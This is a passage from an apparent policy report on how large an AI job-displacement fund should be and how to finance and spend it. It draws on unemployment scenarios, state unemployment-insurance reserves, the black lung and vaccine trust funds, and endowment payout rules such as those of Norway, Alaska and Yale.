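All three are assumptions. The number of people comes from the expected rise in the unemployment rate and the size of the labor force, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at 170.7 million in October 2026. The labor force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), so 170 million is close enough for this estimate.

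Support of $30,000 a year would cover $2,000 monthly payments and leave $500 a month for training and running the program. That is about 44 percent of average private-sector pay, which was $1,307 a week in October, or roughly $68,000 a year. Legislators could easily choose a different amount. Senator Kelly's bill would replace at least 75 percent of wages, a rate of about $51,000 a year for someone on average pay, but only for 26 weeks.

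The number of years of peak spending the fund must cover depends on how unemployment rises and falls. If unemployment climbs evenly for three years and falls evenly for three, it averages half its peak, so the six years cost as much as three years at the peak. If it reaches its peak and stays there for a decade, the fund pays for ten years at that level.

The table applies both shapes to five forecasts. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected 6 percent unemployment in their rapid case, 2.2 points above the 3.8 percent that Korinek and colleagues treat as normal.

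| Forecast | Extra unemployment | Extra unemployed people | Cost of one peak year | Six-year wave | Ten years at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 0.1 points | 0.2 million | $5 billion | $15 billion | $51 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 0.6 points | 1.0 million | $31 billion | $92 billion | $306 billion |
| Substantial scenario | 0.8 points | 1.4 million | $41 billion | $122 billion | $408 billion |
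| Economists' rapid case | 2.2 points | 3.7 million | $112 billion | $337 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Extreme scenario | 8.1 points | 13.8 million | $413 billion | $1.24 trillion | $4.1 trillion |

The extreme scenario ends in January 2030, probably before unemployment peaks, so $1.24 trillion may be too little for a wave of job loss that starts that way.

### Which input matters most

Extra unemployment varies 81-fold between the modest and extreme scenarios. Changing the shape from a six-year wave to a ten-year plateau multiplies the cost by 3.3, and raising support from $30,000 to 75 percent of average pay multiplies it by 1.7. The peak therefore matters far more than anything else in the table. It is also the input legislators have the least control over, though they can choose how generous the payments are.

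The substantial scenario's peak increase in unemployment, 0.8 points, depends heavily on how fast pay for cognitive work adjusts to falling demand. When Korinek and colleagues made pay adjust more slowly, without changing AI's abilities or adoption, unemployment in 2030 was 4.9 or 5.2 percent instead of 4.6 percent. That raises the yearly cost from $41 billion to $56 billion or $71 billion.

The peak is a less reliable guide when a wave is long and low. Supporting Goldman's 15 million displaced workers for six months each would cost $225 billion, more than twice the $92 billion in the table. The difference arises because displacement spread over a decade or more lasts much longer than six years. If each search took eighteen months, the cost would be $675 billion. For a slow wave, a designer would do better to start from the number of people displaced and the length of their searches.

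None of these figures includes help for people who take a lower-paying job. If the fund also paid wage insurance covering half of a 15 percent pay cut for two years, a worker on average pay would receive about $10,200. Paying that to 15 million people would add $153 billion, increasing the $225 billion by about two-thirds.

The figures also leave out people who stop looking for work. In the economists' rapid case, labor force participation falls by 3.5 percentage points by 2030, or about 9.6 million adults. The economists attributed roughly half of the decline to 2050 to AI. If half of the decline to 2030 were also due to AI and the fund supported those people, the cost of a peak year would rise from $112 billion to about $257 billion.

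Keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI would cost far more. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, this would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. If the economy would have produced $30 trillion without AI, that is about $3.6 trillion a year, nearly nine times the $413 billion in the table. About 70 percent of the transfer would replace the full pay from cognitive jobs that disappear, which averages far more than $30,000 a year. The rest would make up for lower pay in the cognitive jobs that remain.

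The 9 percent figure probably somewhat overstates what people lose, because Korinek and colleagues base it on total pay in cognitive occupations. About 22 million cognitive jobs disappear in the scenario while unemployment rises by about 14 million, so some 8 million people must have moved to other occupations, where pay has gone up by a third. They would not need full compensation. Still, a promise to cover all affected workers' losses would cost the government trillions of dollars a year, and Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for a transfer of that size in response to new technology.

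### An idle dollar against a missing one

The costs in the table range from $15 billion to $4.1 trillion, and the table gives no basis for choosing among them. One way to choose is to compare the harm of collecting a dollar more than workers need with the harm of falling a dollar short.

Suppose the fund already holds some amount, and a legislature is thinking of adding one more dollar. Let p be the chance that workers will need more than the fund holds. If they do, the extra dollar avoids a loss of b. If they don't, the dollar sits idle at a cost of a. Adding it makes sense as long as

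p × b > (1 − p) × a, which is the same as p > a / (a + b)

The legislature should therefore keep adding money until the chance of running short has fallen to a/(a + b), where a is the cost of each idle dollar and b is the cost of each dollar the fund is short. If a is 25 cents and b is 75 cents, that chance is 25 percent. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy.

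Estimating a and b is harder than the algebra. The fund can invest idle money, and the government can eventually return it. If the fund earns 4 percent a year and the firms that paid the tax would have earned 7 percent, an idle dollar costs about 20 cents over six years. The earlier example with funds of $20 billion, $100 billion and $200 billion treated an idle dollar as a total loss, which makes a equal to $1 and favors small funds. The actual value of a also depends on what legislators do with a surplus, and it is much closer to $1 if they spend the money on something of little value.

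For each dollar the fund is short, b is the harm done minus the dollar the government did not have to collect. If a dollar of unpaid support does $2 of harm, through lost homes and failing local shops, b is $1. The value of b is lower if the government can quickly borrow the missing money.

If a is 20 cents and b is $1, the acceptable chance of the fund running short is about one in six, or 17 percent. If the three scenarios are six-year waves with the same Forecasting Research Institute odds as before (39, 47 and 14 percent), a $122 billion fund runs short only in the extreme scenario. That chance is 14 percent, below the 17 percent limit, so the fund is large enough.

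Covering a scenario with a 14 percent chance is worthwhile only if b is more than about six times a, since 0.86 / 0.14 is 6.1. The $15 billion fund is best if b is less than about two-thirds of a, and the $122 billion fund is best for values in between. Two people could therefore disagree by a factor of nine about the relative cost of idle and missing money and still agree on $122 billion. Kelly's bill would start with $30 billion, which is twice what the modest wave requires but only a quarter of what the substantial one does.

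Near the boundary, though, a small change in the estimates can change which fund is best. With a at 20 cents, the legislature should build the $1.24 trillion fund if a missing dollar does more than $2.23 of harm, and the $122 billion fund if it does less. Nobody can measure the harm that precisely. The jump is so large because the calculation allows only three futures, none of which calls for a fund between those two sizes.

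In addition, the 14 percent is the economists' estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress, not of the extreme scenario's 11.9 percent unemployment. If progress were rapid, they expected unemployment to be only half that rate. Some presumably thought 11.9 percent was possible, but the institute did not ask them how likely it was.

If the chance of something like the extreme scenario is 5 percent, covering it is worthwhile only if a missing dollar is at least 19 times as bad as an idle one. At 2 percent the ratio has to be 49, and at 25 percent only three. The 14 percent applies more consistently to the economists' own rapid case, which costs $337 billion over a six-year wave. Someone who thinks a missing dollar is more than six times as bad as an idle one would then want a fund of that size, or a larger one if it also supported people who leave the labor force. A $1.24 trillion fund can't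 be justified by these odds and would need a separate judgment about the extreme scenario.

The formula also assumes that every dollar of shortfall does the same harm. Harm probably rises faster than the shortfall, so the formula produces a fund that is somewhat too small when a very bad future is possible.

### How states size unemployment reserves

American states already have a method for sizing a reserve against job loss. Each state runs its own unemployment insurance, collects taxes mainly from employers, and builds up a trust fund in good years to pay benefits in recessions. Federal law sets no minimum for these funds, but the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026) publishes a test for each state, called the average high cost multiple. It takes three steps:

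1. Divide the fund's balance by all the wages that the state's covered employers pay in a year.
2. For each of the last 20 years, divide the benefits paid by that year's wages, and average the three highest results.
3. Divide the first number by the second.

Arkansas, for example, holds about $1 billion, or 1.55 percent of a year's wages. Costs in its three most expensive years averaged 1.46 percent of wages, so its multiple is 1.06. Colorado has slightly more money but a much bigger payroll, so its fund equals 0.55 percent of wages. Costs in its most expensive years averaged 1.36 percent, so its multiple is 0.40.

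A federal advisory council proposed the recommended minimum of 1.0 in the mid-1990s. The U.S. Department of Labor describes this as enough to pay a year of benefits at an average recession level. Dividing by wages matters because a dollar balance means little by itself. Wisconsin's fund, for example, is the largest it has ever been but is still below 1.0, according to the state's workforce department (Wisconsin DWD, 2026).

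At the start of 2026, 18 of 53 states and territories met the minimum, down from 31 at the start of 2020. State funds together held $75.3 billion, and two borrowers owed the federal government $21.4 billion, nearly all of it owed by California. California's fund held about $20 million and last met the minimum in 1990. The state's employers are paying for the debt through a federal payroll tax of 1.8 percent for 2025, up from the usual 0.6 percent.

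Meeting the minimum did not protect states from the pandemic either. Just beforehand, 31 states were above 1.0, but states' combined federal loans reached $54.7 billion in April 2021. Many states later used federal relief money to pay down their loans. The standard covers an average bad recession, and 2020 was worse.

Part of the problem is that states tax each worker's wages only up to a certain amount, and in many states that amount does not rise as pay rises. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues that states could reduce the risk of insolvency by setting the taxable amount as a share of the average wage.

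Past peaks are still a sensible guide for states, because recessions recur, benefit rules change slowly, and a 20-year period usually includes at least one severe downturn. There is no comparable record for job losses caused by AI. Employers blamed AI for about 1,200 job cuts in October 2026. If they did the same every month and each worker stayed out of work for a year, supporting those workers would cost about $430 million a year. That is roughly a thousandth of the cost of a peak year in the extreme scenario, so a fund sized to past AI job losses would be far too small for that scenario.

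A designer could size the fund by using an ordinary recession as a stand-in for AI job loss. Unemployment peaked slightly below 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, almost 6 points above its level in November 2026. One year of $30,000 payments to that many extra people would cost about $300 billion. That is close to the $337 billion for the economists' rapid case, but mostly by coincidence. The recession standard covers only one year because layoffs in a recession soon subside and employers' taxes then refill the fund. An AI wave could last six years or more, and a lasting fall in the demand for labor would leave the fund no period of low claims in which to recover.

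A transition fund also could not rely much on the states' reserves. Even if the states had no other claims to pay, their $75.3 billion would cover costs at the extreme scenario's peak for just over two months. The department projects that state balances, net of loans, will reach $132.4 billion by 2031, which would cover nearly four months.

### Two federal funds of the wrong size

Congress has twice taxed a product to finance a trust fund that compensates people harmed by it. One fund has been in debt for almost its entire life, and the other has far more money than it has needed.

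The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays benefits to coal miners disabled by black lung disease, and to their survivors, when no mining company can be made to pay. Congress created it in 1977 to move the cost from taxpayers to the coal industry, and finances it with a tax on each ton of coal sold in the United States. *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the fund's spending had consistently exceeded its revenue and that it had borrowed almost every year since 1979. Federal law doesn't limit this borrowing, so the debt and interest kept growing.

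In 2008, Congress forgave $6.4 billion of the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund's debt and refinanced the other $6.5 billion, expecting the fund's yearly surpluses to pay that off. Those surpluses depended on a tax on coal, and coal production soon fell sharply. The tax on underground coal is $1.10 a ton, the same as in 1986, after Congress reversed a temporary cut of about 55 percent in 2022. But miners' monthly payments rise with federal pay because they are a fixed percentage of a federal salary grade.

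In its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification Black Lung Disability Trust Fund*, the U.S. Department of Labor expects the fund to pay $115 million in benefits and $291 million in interest in 2027. That is about $13,400 in benefits and $34,000 in interest for each of its roughly 8,600 beneficiaries. The coal tax will cover running costs and 44 percent of the benefits, and the fund will need $4.24 billion in new Treasury loans, mostly to repay earlier ones.

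This happened because the fund began with too little revenue and the interest on its early loans grew while the industry it taxed was shrinking, not because claims surged. According to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026), the number of people receiving black lung benefits, including those whom mining companies pay directly, fell from nearly 57,000 in 2004 to about 22,500 in 2025. Disease also outlasts mining, and the worst form of black lung has become more common in recent years even as coal output has fallen.

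AI use is growing, so revenue from a tax on it would not decline as coal tax revenue has, unless competition drove AI prices down faster than use grew.

The Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund has the opposite problem. Under a 1986 law, people injured by certain vaccines can receive compensation without proving that a manufacturer was at fault. Compensation for pain and suffering is capped at $250,000. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25. *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025) reports that the fund held $4.70 billion on November 30, 2025. In the first two months of fiscal year 2026, it earned $30.5 million from its investments and $18.3 million from the tax.

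The fund is so large because nearly everyone gets vaccinated and very few people are injured. HRSA (2026), the federal health agency that runs the program, reports that about one person is compensated for every million doses. The program has paid out about $5.6 billion since 1988, or roughly $150 million a year. At that pace the balance would last about 32 years with no further income. Congress set the tax at a fixed amount per dose, with no formula to lower it when claims turned out to be rare.

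The surplus's growth has slowed. BondPro's *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2024), a Treasury statement, shows investments of about $4.6 billion in September 2024, only slightly less than the balance fourteen months later. According to a PolicyRisk summary, a bill before Congress would raise the tax to $2.20 and cover COVID-19 and other vaccines. New kinds of claim could use up a surplus that looks excessive for the old ones. A transition fund could face the same problem if lawmakers later extended eligibility to young people who can't get hired.

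By the two-error rule, the vaccine fund's mistake of collecting too much looks fairly cheap, because the idle money earns interest and people overpaid by only a dollar or two at a time. Delays hurt claimants more than any lack of money does, since cases generally take two to three years. The black lung fund's shortfall was expensive, but taxpayers bore the cost, because the fund could borrow without limit and so could always pay its beneficiaries.

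The size a fund needs therefore depends partly on what happens when money runs short. Under the vaccine law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund*, the government then pays claims in the order they were decided. In a transition fund, that rule would leave the last people to lose their jobs with nothing, probably when job losses were at their worst. The Pacific dock employers' agreement of 1960 instead cut everyone's benefits in the same proportion. A fund with either rule has a high b and needs a large reserve. If a fund can borrow as freely as the black lung fund, it could start with much less, as long as someone eventually repays the loans.

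## Saving in advance, borrowing, or using the general budget

A government can collect taxes for displaced workers before, during or after the job losses. If it saves in advance, which is called prefunding, it invests the tax money and spends it down once the job losses come. If it borrows, it sells bonds while people are out of work and raises taxes later to repay the debt. If it uses the general budget, it pays each year's costs out of that year's taxes and keeps no separate fund.

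Suppose displaced workers will need $100 billion, in five yearly payments of $20 billion starting six years from now. The government earns 4 percent on savings, pays 4 percent on debt, and takes ten years to repay what it borrows.

| | Taxes in the five years before | Taxes in the five years during | Taxes in the ten years after | Total taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save first | $16.4 billion a year | 0 | 0 | $82 billion |
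| General budget | 0 | $20 billion a year | 0 | $100 billion |
| Borrow | 0 | 0 | $13.4 billion a year | $134 billion |

Saving first adds up to less than the other plans only because of interest. Valued at the start of the wave, each plan costs taxpayers $89 billion. The plans differ in who pays and in what happens if the forecast is wrong.

If the wave of job losses is twice as large as expected, the savings run out in the third year. If it starts three years early, the fund holds only about $34 billion and covers less than two years of payments. If it is a tenth of the expected size, $80 billion goes unspent. A government that borrows avoids all three problems because it learns how much it needs before it raises the money.

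Saving first also means collecting the tax before most automation profits have been earned. If AI revenue is $200 billion a year, raising $16.4 billion would take about 8 percent of it, well above the 3 percent in Representative Casar's bill.

### The case for saving first

A household whose main earner might be laid off saves more than one with a secure income, even if both expect to earn the same on average, because a dollar matters more in a bad year. Economists call this precautionary saving. A government that might face a severe wave of job loss has a similar reason to save, because displaced families would value support most then.

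The analogy is weaker because the country as a whole may be richer in the severe future. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than without AI. Displaced workers would be short of money, but the government could tax those who gained. Dynan and colleagues could not tell whether faster growth from AI calls for more public saving or less. Expected gains might justify spending more now, higher returns might justify saving more, and households and firms would change their own saving too. The precautionary argument is strongest for "so-so" automation, which would produce few gains to tax.

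Another premise is that the government will have little room to borrow. The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in thirty years. Dynan and colleagues estimate that AI-driven growth would lower the final figure by 39 to 49 points if Congress changed nothing, which still leaves debt well above today's level. In their mildest scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from federal programs shrinking relative to the economy, which past Congresses have mostly not allowed. Their most disruptive scenario has twice the extra growth but lowers debt by no more than 49 points, because the gains go to owners of capital, whose income from it is taxed less. They put that tax rate at about 15 percent, compared with 25.9 percent on the top fifth's income overall.

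The cost of borrowing during a wave of job losses is also hard to predict. In *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), slides for a Bank of England lecture, AI investment raises interest rates, while worried workers save more, which lowers them. Dynan and colleagues found that if faster growth left interest rates unchanged, debt after thirty years would be 12 points lower than in their mildest scenario.

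Still, $100 billion is a third of one percent of a $30 trillion economy, and even the $1.24 trillion wave would add only about four percentage points to the debt ratio. Limited borrowing capacity becomes a serious problem if the loss of work lasts, or if Congress promises to replace all the income that cognitive workers lose. In the extreme scenario, replacing all of that income would add debt equal to about 9 percent of GDP every year.

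Supporters of saving first also argue that legislatures act slowly. Economists need time to gather data and understand a change, and politicians then need time to agree. Dynan and colleagues write that much of the policy debate over the surge in Chinese imports came only after the damage had become entrenched. They add that if AI's gains go mainly to wealthy owners, those owners may become powerful enough to block some policies.

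This is a good reason to legislate early, but it does not require collecting money early. A law that already authorizes payments and borrowing would work as fast as a full fund. A full fund also doesn't help if the offices that pay it out are slow. According to a policy framework Anthropic published in June 2026, many states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic.

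The last premise is that shares in AI companies cost less now than they will once the profits arrive, but today's price already includes the profits that investors expect. Suppose investors see a 14 percent chance that AI will replace many workers and $10 billion of AI shares will become worth $40 billion, and an 86 percent chance that the shares will fall to $6 billion. On average the shares will be worth $10.8 billion, which is an ordinary return. The benefit of buying early is that the government would have $40 billion if AI did replace many workers, when they would need the money. If it waited until that outcome was obvious, it would pay four times as much for the same shares.

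If the government borrows to buy the shares, it owes $10 billion plus interest in either scenario. Dynan and colleagues call this a leveraged bet. They also note that much of an AI company's value may build up before it sells shares to the public. To share in that growth, a fund would have to buy into private companies, which is complicated and would produce some conspicuous losses.

### Accounts that must start early

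Anthropic proposes saving in advance through individual accounts. The federal government already seeds investment accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults entering work and people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to every working-age adult. Account holders could use the money for retraining or moving, and the government could fund the accounts partly with AI company shares.

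Anthropic argues that the accounts "must start before disruption is visible" because they need time to grow. If the government puts $5,000 into an account that earns 7 percent a year, the account holds about $38,000 after thirty years but only $6,100 after three, enough for three months of support at $2,000 a month. Anthropic concedes that the accounts do not cushion job losses that come soon and says the government must pair them with income support.

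The accounts are also expensive for the protection they give, because most of the money goes to people who keep their jobs. Giving $5,000 to each of 170 million workers would cost $850 billion, more than two-thirds of the cost of the six-year wave in the extreme scenario. The accounts may still make sense as a way to spread ownership of AI, which is a different goal from supporting displaced workers.

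### The case for waiting

Money saved now can't be spent on other needs. If AI makes the country much richer, saving in advance also taxes a poorer generation to help a richer one, though displaced workers in the richer generation may be worse off than anyone who paid the tax.

A government that waits a year or two may also learn which scenario is unfolding and can base the size of its response on that evidence.

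The economist Robert Barro gave another reason in 1979, in a theory now called tax smoothing. The damage a tax does by discouraging work or investment rises roughly with the square of its rate, so doubling the rate about quadruples the damage. Keeping tax rates steady and borrowing to cover temporary surges in spending, such as those during wars and recessions, therefore does less damage than raising taxes sharply in those years.

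In the $100 billion example, a steady tax of $5.4 billion a year for twenty years would cover the full cost. That is 2.7 percent of $200 billion in AI revenue, while paying from the general budget would require a 10 percent rate for five years. Under the squared rule, the steady tax does about a quarter as much damage. Its advantage is much smaller if the money comes from all federal taxes, because an extra $20 billion a year hardly changes their rates.

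Steady taxes begin before the wave, so Barro's theory supports some saving, in an amount that depends on the odds. If there is a 14 percent chance that the $100 billion will be needed, and otherwise nothing will be, the smoothest plan collects about $750 million a year for the first five years. If the wave then comes, the tax rises to about $7.6 billion a year for the next fifteen years, and the government borrows to cover the gap. If it doesn't come, the government can return the $4 billion it has saved. Under these odds, tax smoothing therefore favors a small tax now and a lot of borrowing if the wave comes. This assumes that the need is temporary. If the loss of work is lasting, debt only postpones the higher tax and adds interest to it.

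### Option value

Waiting can be valuable even to a planner who doesn't mind risk. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, considered decisions that can't be undone, such as building on wild land. If better information is coming, leaving the land wild has an extra value, now called option value, because the owner can still build later. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment, comparing the chance to invest in a project to a financial option that a firm gives up when it commits the money.

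Suppose Congress could spend $10 billion on training centers that would be worth $30 billion in a severe wave of job loss and nothing otherwise, and that a severe wave has a 40 percent chance. Building now has an average net value of $2 billion (0.4 × 30 − 10). If Congress waits a year to learn whether the wave will be severe, and builds only if it will be, the average net value is $8 billion (0.4 × 20), so the option to wait is worth $6 billion. But if the delay reduced the centers' value in a severe wave by more than $15 billion, building now would be better.

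The choice depends mainly on which steps would be hard to undo. A government that collects a tax can lower it or refund the money, so saving first limits its later choices less than building training centers does. Workers can't easily undo the sale of a house or five years out of their occupation. If those are the irreversible losses, the argument for protecting wild land, that development is hard to reverse, also favors acting early, and the government can keep its options open by setting aside a small fund.

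Taking shares is harder to reverse than setting a tax rate. Dynan and colleagues think public ownership would better survive changes of government, because giving up stakes faces larger political and legal obstacles. That is a reason to wait before adopting Senator Sanders's proposal to take half of every large AI company. But waiting is more dangerous if the companies' owners are gaining the power to block the transfer, so the decision depends partly on a judgment about how fast their power will grow.

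Dynan and colleagues suggest starting policies now on a small scale, such as a modernized version of trade adjustment assistance or modest public purchases of shares, and expanding them if the harder scenarios occur. They do not estimate what this would cost if AI's effects turn out to be mild, but think the cost might not be large.

### States that ran out of money

American states save in advance for unemployment benefits, and a state whose fund runs out can borrow from the federal government. Many had low reserves when the 2007–09 recession began. According to the Niskanen Center, a majority took federal loans, and employers in 22 states faced federal tax penalties as a result. Eight states financed the debt through private borrowing, such as bonds.

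Repayment took most of a decade. At the end of 2013, states still owed $20.7 billion to the federal government and about $9.5 billion to private lenders, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. They had repaid nearly all of it by the end of 2019, but after the pandemic began they borrowed again, and by the end of 2020 they owed the federal government $45.5 billion. States have borrowed $111.5 billion from the federal government since the start of 2020, and California borrowed more than half of that.

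Several states also cut benefits after the 2007–09 recession. Florida and North Carolina reduced the maximum duration from 26 weeks to as few as 12 when unemployment is low. The effect showed in 2020, when more than 20 percent of Florida's claimants used up their benefits, compared with 6 percent nationally, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. An estimated 25 percent of Florida's unemployed received benefits, compared with 90 percent in California.

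Borrowing let California keep paying unemployment benefits, and its employers are now paying for the loans. Employers normally receive a credit against most of their federal unemployment tax. When a state is slow to repay, the credit shrinks by 0.3 percentage points a year, which raises the tax by another $21 per worker each year (CalTax, a California taxpayers' association, 2025). The extra tax came to $396 million in 2023. By May 2026 it had totaled $5.97 billion, according to CalTax's *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026), and the debt was still growing. The state also owed $628 million in interest for 2025.

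The extra tax is a poor model for a transition fund because it is a tax on employing people. An insurer that replaces ten clerks with software stops paying it for those ten, while a rival that keeps its clerks pays more each year. Employers also pay the same amount for a cleaner as for a lawyer, because the tax applies only to the first $7,000 of each worker's pay.

New York used general taxes instead. South Shore Press' *New York State Pays Off Multi-Billion Dollar Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Debt* reports that the state's fiscal 2026 budget paid off a federal loan of nearly $7 billion, and that the governor said the repayment would allow higher benefits and cut costs for businesses.

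Thin reserves did not always lead to debt. Arizona last met the recommended reserve in 2008 but has not borrowed from the federal government since 2020. A transition fund could not count on relief money like the pandemic aid that helped other states.

The federal government rewards states that save. A state can borrow without interest if it repays within the same year, but only if it has recently met the recommended reserve and kept its taxes up. Eighteen states qualified in 2026. Congress could attach a similar condition to a transition fund, letting it borrow cheaply only if it had first collected a set amount.

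### The case against a separate fund

Some writers would skip the fund and improve existing programs. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), Matt Bruenig, a columnist who writes about the welfare state, argues that losing a job to AI is an ordinary problem for a modern economy. At any time most Americans don't have a job, because they are children, retired, ill, caring for someone or between jobs, and workers already move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Countries know how to support these people, with generous unemployment benefits and with child care, education and health care that do not depend on having a job. General taxes pay for these programs, and an economy that AI makes more productive can afford them more easily.

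Bruenig also doubts that AI developers will collect enormous profits, because one service lets customers switch among 650 models, many of them free to download. If he is right, general taxes will be a safer source of money than a levy on developers. He does support more public ownership and targeted corporate taxes, so his objection is to treating AI as a special case.

In *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, published in The Argument, Martha Gimbel favors unemployment insurance on practical grounds. It already operates in every state, expands automatically when layoffs rise, and doesn't require establishing why a person lost a job. Nobody can predict whom AI will affect. About ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but the job is now more popular than ever. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would have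 wasted money. Gimbel would repair unemployment insurance first, since it struggled with pandemic claims and leaves many people out.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) that uncertainty about the pace and size of job loss is no excuse for failing to help workers today. In a September column, it had called for federal minimum standards for the funding and benefits of unemployment insurance, and suggested a modest weekly allowance for job seekers who don't qualify, including new graduates and the self-employed. Better unemployment insurance would help whatever the pace and scale of job loss, which makes it easier to defend than a large reserve.

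But that organization does not think unemployment insurance is enough. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would need other responses as well. Benefits usually last 26 weeks and replace about half of a worker's pay, up to a cap, and they stop when the person takes a new job, even one that pays much less.

### Falling payroll taxes and slow legislatures

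A common reply to Bruenig and Gimbel is that AI will shrink the tax revenue that pays for the safety net, because the United States taxes labor more heavily than capital. Anthropic points out that revenue would fall just as the cost of support rises.

In the extreme scenario, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45.2 percent while output rises by 32.4 percent, so total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI (1.324 × 45.2 / 60 = 0.997). A tax on all wages would therefore raise about the same amount. The federal unemployment tax would raise less because it depends on the number of jobs, which would be about 8 percent lower. Neither tax would grow to cover 14 million more unemployed people. Congress could fix this by paying for unemployment benefits out of taxes on profits or consumption, without setting up a separate fund.

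Slow and unreliable legislatures are a bigger problem for the general budget. In 2025 Congress made deep cuts to food assistance and Medicaid, which provides health care to people on low incomes. Bruenig would rely on programs like these. The United States also spends less than a fifth of the average for advanced economies on training and job-search help, relative to GDP, according to Dynan and colleagues. Bruenig's approach would work best in a country that already had the welfare state he describes.

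A separate fund also needs a vote from Congress, and a later Congress could spend the money on something else. The fund's main advantage is that lawmakers can vote before the crisis, when they have time to work out the details. It also gives workers income while lawmakers debate the rest of the response.

The amount to save could therefore be based on how long Congress needs to pass new taxes or authorize borrowing. If it needs a year, the fund must cover the first year of payments. A wave that climbs evenly for three years costs about a sixth as much in its first year as in a year at its peak, which is $69 billion in the extreme scenario and $7 billion in the substantial one. If Congress needs two years, the fund must cover about $275 billion in the extreme scenario. Each month that a standing law cuts from the delay reduces the amount the government has to collect in advance.

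## Spending rules of wealth funds and endowments

A government that has saved money for displaced workers must decide how much to withdraw each year. Norway's oil fund, Alaska's Permanent Fund and university endowments such as Yale's use formulas that limit withdrawals so that the money lasts forever. Such formulas may not suit a fund meant to support workers through a wave of displacement.

### Spending the real return

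A fund keeps its purchasing power if it spends only its real return, meaning what it earns above inflation. Suppose a $1 trillion fund earns 7 percent in a year when prices rise 3 percent. It makes $70 billion, but $30 billion of that has to stay in the fund to make up for higher prices, which leaves $40 billion to spend. In general,

yearly payout = (expected return − expected inflation) × value of the fund

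In *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?*, the Yale economist James Tobin (1974) gave the ethical reason for this. He called trustees "guardians of the future against the claims of the present" and wanted them to "preserve equity among generations" (quoted in Yu, *Yale's endowment, explained*). On this view, a student in 2076 should get as much from the endowment as a student today.

Funds once followed a simpler rule and spent only their interest and dividends. In *A Rules-Based Permanent-Endowment Model for Alaska*, a paper for the trustees of Alaska's fund, Rietveld (2024) explains that this worked around 1980, when bonds paid high interest. As rates fell, that income dropped well below even a cautious spending rate of 4 percent of a fund's value. Investors bought more shares and counted rising prices as part of the return.

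The forecast of the real return can be too high or too low, though. A fund that spends 4 percent a year and earns only 3 percent above inflation loses about two-fifths of its purchasing power in fifty years. Yale may have spent too little. Its investment returns averaged 12 percent a year in the decade to June 2022, and Yu calculates that the university could have spent another 3 percent of the endowment each year and the endowment would still have kept up with inflation. Yale's investment office replied that those ten years were an extraordinary bull market and not a full market cycle.

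Tobin's principle fits a university's steady needs, but displacement could fall mostly on people working in the next ten or fifteen years. In that case, a transition fund that saved an equal share for workers in 2076, who will probably be richer, would withhold money from the people who needed it most.

### Three formulas

Norway's government takes money from its fund each year to cover its budget deficit. The guideline is

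payout = 3% × value of the fund at the end of last year

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* puts the expected real return on Norway's wealth fund at 4 percent from 2001 and 3 percent since the 2018 budget. For a $1 trillion fund that spends its expected return, that cut would lower the yearly payout from $40 billion to $30 billion. Norway spent 2.6 percent of its fund in 2025 and planned to spend 2.7 percent in 2026, according to the government's *The Revised National Budget*.

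Norway's 3 percent guideline applies to the structural deficit, which leaves out the effects of booms and slumps. When a recession raises spending on unemployment benefits and lowers tax revenue, Norway can draw more without counting it against the guideline. Its rule is therefore the only one of the three with a built-in response to unemployment.

Alaska's formula uses an average:

payout = 5% × average value over the first five of the last six fiscal years

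The Alaska Permanent Fund's yearly payout is 5 percent of its average value over five years. The average leaves out the latest year, so legislators know the figure before they write the budget. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* gives the year-end values for 2021 to 2025, which average $79.9 billion, making the payout for fiscal 2027 $4.0 billion. This is only about 4.3 percent of the fund's value in June 2026, because the fund has grown. When the fund shrank by nearly 7 percent in fiscal 2022, the next year's payout still rose by more than 9 percent.

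Yale mixes last year's spending with a share of the fund:

payout = 80% × last year's payout + 20% × 5.25% × value at the start of last year

According to Yale University's *Financial Report 2024–2025* (2025), the university adjusts its calculated endowment spending for inflation and taxes, and keeps it between 4.0 and 6.5 percent of the endowment's inflation-adjusted value at the start of the previous year. Changes in the endowment's value affect spending gradually. The endowment gained 40.2 percent in fiscal 2021 and was then roughly flat for about four years, but spending still rose 7 percent in fiscal 2025 because of that gain.

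Of the 270 institutions in Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices* (2026), 75 percent spend a percentage of a moving average of their endowment's market value, as Alaska does. Another 15 percent use a mixed rule like Yale's, and 7 percent raise last year's spending by inflation or a fixed percentage.

### A crash and a surge in need

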